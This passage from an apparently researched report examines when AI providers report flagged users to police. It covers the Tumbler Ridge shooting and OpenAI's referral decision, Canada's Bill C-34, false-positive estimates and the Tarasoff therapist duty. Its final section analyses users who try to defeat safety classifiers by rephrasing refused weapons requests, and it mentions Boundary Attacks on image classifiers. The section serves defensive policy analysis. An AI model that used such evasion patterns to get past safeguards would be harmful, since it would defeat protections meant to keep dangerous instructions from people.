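If an American provider traces an attack to an address in Canada, it may complain to the FBI under the same exception as for a domestic attack, and the FBI can ask the Canadian police for help. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception doesn't appear to let the provider give the contents of communications directly to foreign police, because it covers disclosure to governmental entities, which the Act defines as American federal, state or local bodies. The provider can instead alert an American agency, which can pass the information on. The same definition makes it easier to give foreign police account records, because the Act lets a provider give those to anyone other than a governmental entity.

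Foreign police who want user content from an American company usually have to go through a treaty procedure, but some countries, including the United Kingdom and Australia, have agreements that let them send orders directly. Under its policy, OpenAI accepts both kinds of request. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order under Irish law and generally directs police from other countries to government-to-government channels. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, due to apply from 18 August 2026, gives authorities in participating member states a more direct route to many online services.

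If the provider's report names a country as the source of the attack, it should give the evidence, since a network address alone proves little. The provider should also preserve the query log while the authorities determine which of them is responsible for the case.

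## When a flagged user should be reported to the police

American law lets a provider report a user in an emergency but rarely requires it, so each company has to decide how serious a danger must look before it calls the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user for violent conversations, and the company closed the account without telling the police. About eight months later, the user killed eight people. The case did not involve an attack on a classifier, but it is useful here because the public record covers every step from the flag to the ban and the decision not to report.

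### From the flag to the killings

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account but did not refer the case to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Software detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case. OpenAI made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Its standard for referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

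On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a teaching assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed herself. Police named her the next day, and on 12 February OpenAI asked the provincial government how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Narcity's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman 'deeply sorry' over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered only after her name was public that she had used a second account, which it then passed to the police. The company's existing system for recognising banned users who returned had missed her.

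### The same standard with a different result

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company found it today. OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, still promises a referral when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk". The company kept the key words but changed how it interprets them, so an outsider could not have predicted either decision on the account from the wording alone.

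The word "imminent" is hard to interpret. If it means within days or weeks, the killings eight months later are not in themselves evidence that OpenAI misapplied its standard in June 2025. Critics would then have to argue that the standard was wrong. But a provider in the United States can't simply drop the word, because the law's emergency exception has its own test of urgency.

A provider that loosens its criteria for reporting users should reassess earlier cases without being asked, at least those its reviewers found hardest. O'Leary writes that the work with experts began "several months ago", so OpenAI's new criteria may have existed before the killings. They could have helped only if OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had already closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked the company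 to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to review earlier cases under the new standard (CityNews, *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C*, 2026).

### What the lawsuits allege

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. By then, the mother of a 12-year-old girl with severe brain injuries had sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing. OpenAI says it saw violent content but no imminent plan.

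In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in California, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses the company of negligence, providing a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings.

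*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral, but not that the reviewers recommended one. The families' lawyers also allege that the company stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. If the reviewers singled out this account as unusually dangerous, OpenAI could have reported it without reporting thousands of others. Both allegations can therefore be true only if OpenAI was seeing thousands of credible threats, in which case this account gave little warning of what would follow.

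The conversations would help to settle this, but OpenAI's lawyers are trying to block the release of thousands of messages. The company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its dealings with the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 18 November, it asked the federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The First Amendment argument seems to answer the complaint about what ChatGPT told the shooter better than the complaint that OpenAI didn't warn the police.

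### The proposed Canadian rules

In late February, the justice minister warned that the government would change the rules itself if OpenAI did not act quickly, The Logic reported. In June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

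The bill is much less strict about reports to the police. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, a service would have to publish its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics on the reports it made. This wording doesn't mention imminence. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. Going by these descriptions, a company without any criteria could comply by saying so. A plaintiff could still cite the guidelines in court as evidence of what a careful company would do.

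British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The culture minister has said he is open to "reasonable" amendments (Global News, *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). On 19 November, a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses, and the bill had not passed either house (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

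### The case for a lower threshold

Those who want providers to report more users rely on five premises:

- some people who go on to kill first write about violence to a chatbot;
- the provider can pick them out from other users who write about violence;
- a strict standard misses many of them;
- the police can do something useful with a report;
- the harm this prevents outweighs the harm to people reported by mistake.

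The Tumbler Ridge case supports the claim that killers sometimes reveal themselves to a chatbot, and it shows that software and reviewers can find such a person. But one success doesn't show how many harmless accounts looked the same. OpenAI practically conceded that a strict standard misses dangerous users when it relaxed its criteria for that reason.

The police could help because they can combine information from several places. The gaming company Roblox had also banned an account belonging to the shooter, over a game that encouraged a virtual shooting spree, and posts elsewhere described psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. Each company saw only part of this, but an officer could in principle have put it together and checked for weapons or earlier emergency calls. A ban, by contrast, takes a tool away from someone who may still be dangerous without it, and the provider can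 no longer see what that person is planning unless it finds their next account.

It is much less certain that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack in February 2026. The police might have found nothing that allowed them to act, or they might have acted and lost contact months later. Eby himself has raised serious questions about the shooter's guns and acknowledged others about the province's mental health system, so the outcome probably depended on more than a report to the police.

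Eby also argues that companies should not set the threshold at all, because their standards differ and nobody outside the companies can enforce them. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it supports a strict rule as much as a lenient one.

### How many innocent people a referral rule would catch

Whether the benefits of reporting outweigh the mistakes depends on how many there are of each. As an illustration with assumed figures, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom will attempt serious violence within a year and have written about it. Monitoring software flags 80 of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then read the flagged conversations and apply one of two standards.

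| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats that reviewers refer | 20 of 80 (25%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Innocent people they refer | 200 of 100,000 (0.2%) | 3,000 of 100,000 (3%) |
| Innocent people for each real threat | 10 | 50 |

The ratio of 50 to 1 understates the harm of relaxing the standard, because it includes cases that the strict standard would have caught anyway. The change adds reports of 40 real threats and 2,800 innocent people, or 70 innocent people for each additional threat. If the police stop one in four of the additional attacks reported to them, the change prevents ten attacks, with 280 mistaken referrals for each one.

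Many people would accept 280 unpleasant visits from the police to prevent a mass shooting, so false alarms alone aren't a decisive argument against a lower threshold. But the number of false alarms per prevented attack depends heavily on how rare the violence is. If there were ten future attackers among the 100 million users instead of 100, and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 2,800 mistaken referrals for each prevented attack.

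A mistaken referral can also harm the person reported. OpenAI said in February that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that over-enforcement raises privacy concerns. Officers who expect a mass murderer may arrive armed and nervous. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, law professor Geist (2026) warns of "police investigations or worse" if the standard for reporting is too low. He adds that the same duty would presumably extend to companies that handle emails, text messages and files stored online, since they also hold what people write.

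The effect on people who need help is harder to estimate. People frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't tell anyone else. If the looser standard led 20,000 of them to stop talking, and one in 2,000 then committed an attack they would otherwise have been talked out of, the standard would cause ten attacks and cancel its whole benefit. The monitor would also catch fewer real attackers if they too learned to keep quiet. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, written by a campaigner against the bill, predicts such self-censorship and expects heavy penalties to push companies into reporting false positives. These are predictions, and the second is weaker because the bill, as Osler describes it, doesn't directly require any reports. But the 41 lawsuits over one failure to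 report already give companies a strong reason to over-report.

The Tumbler Ridge case can't show where the right balance lies, because the public almost never learns about a flagged account unless a killing follows. Geist therefore argues that OpenAI should be judged by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and that companies should have to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. Those numbers would help, but to calculate the ratio in the table, the police would also have to tell the provider or a regulator how many reports led them to a real threat.

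### The comparison with a therapist

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's, because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student told a psychologist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. About two months later, the student killed her. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A later statute limits therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

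OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may defeat the legal claim but not the moral one, because the therapist's duty rests on knowing about a danger that the victim cannot see, and a company whose reviewers have read a threat may know about it too.

The comparison with therapists fails in other ways too. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can arrange more frequent sessions or hospital treatment before breaking confidence. OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. Even if the company now consults mental health experts on difficult cases, those experts have not examined the user. An overcautious therapist might wrongly report a few patients in a career, but a provider that applies the same degree of caution to hundreds of millions of people could wrongly report many more.

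A therapist's duty usually concerns a particular victim, whom the therapist can warn directly. When a user talks about shooting people in general, the provider can warn only the police. In *Tarasoff*, the police had already received a warning, and the woman died anyway. The case therefore supports a duty to act on a known threat, but gives little support to the idea that calling the police is enough.

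### When the user is trying to defeat a safeguard

A person who attacks a safeguard classifier may never mention violence. They may ask for instructions to make a weapon, then rephrase the request forty times after being refused. Repeated attempts are less likely to be a misunderstanding, especially if they continue after a clear warning. OpenAI's April policy lists repeated misuse and sophisticated attempts to evade safeguards among its "hard cases", but doesn't specify how much weight reviewers should give them.

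Persistence is good evidence that someone wants to get past the classifier, but it doesn't show that they want to hurt anyone, because people with no such wish also persist. Anthropic's invited testers persisted because the company had asked them to. Others keep trying because they treat a refusal as a puzzle or think it was a mistake.

Suppose a classifier blocks weapons questions from 10,000 users, of whom ten want to cause harm, 500 are testers and the rest are curious or have an innocent reason to ask. If 80% of the malicious users, 90% of the testers and 5% of the others persist, the persistent users will include 8 malicious users, 450 testers and about 475 others. The share of malicious users is then about 0.9%, up from 0.1%, but more than 99% of the persistent users are still harmless. If the provider could recognise and exclude 400 of these testers through a registered programme or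 an identity check, the share would rise to 1.5%.

Reviewers can learn more from what a user keeps asking about than from the number of attempts. Testers often move between unrelated subjects to see where the safeguard fails. Someone who stays with one weapon and begins to ask where to buy the materials, or how many people it would affect in a particular building, is less likely to be a tester. The strongest evidence is still separate from the attempt to defeat the safeguard: a named target, a date, a purchase or a grievance against the people at risk. Such evidence can justify a referral even after a single request. Without it, further attempts by a user who has already made many add little to the case for a referral.

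The provider should also consider whether the attack succeeded. If the classifier blocked every request, the user has gained little from the service, and the provider can keep blocking while it asks the user for an explanation. If the user obtained accurate and dangerous instructions, they will still have them after a ban, and the police may be the only people who can prevent their use. If the instructions are for a weapon that could kill thousands, the provider might reasonably report the user at a much lower probability of intent than it would require for a threat against one person. A researcher's successful attack looks the same in the log, so the provider should first check whether the user has reported the weakness, unless other evidence suggests there is no time.

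For image classifiers, the number of attempts is even weaker evidence of intent. A program sends the thousands of queries in a Boundary Attack, and its user may have typed only one command. The count depends on how many queries the attack requires, so it doesn't show how determined the user is. To judge intent, an investigator has to look at what the picture was for, such as the six handgun listings in the invented attack on the marketplace. Those listings would justify a report about illegal sales however many queries the seller had needed.
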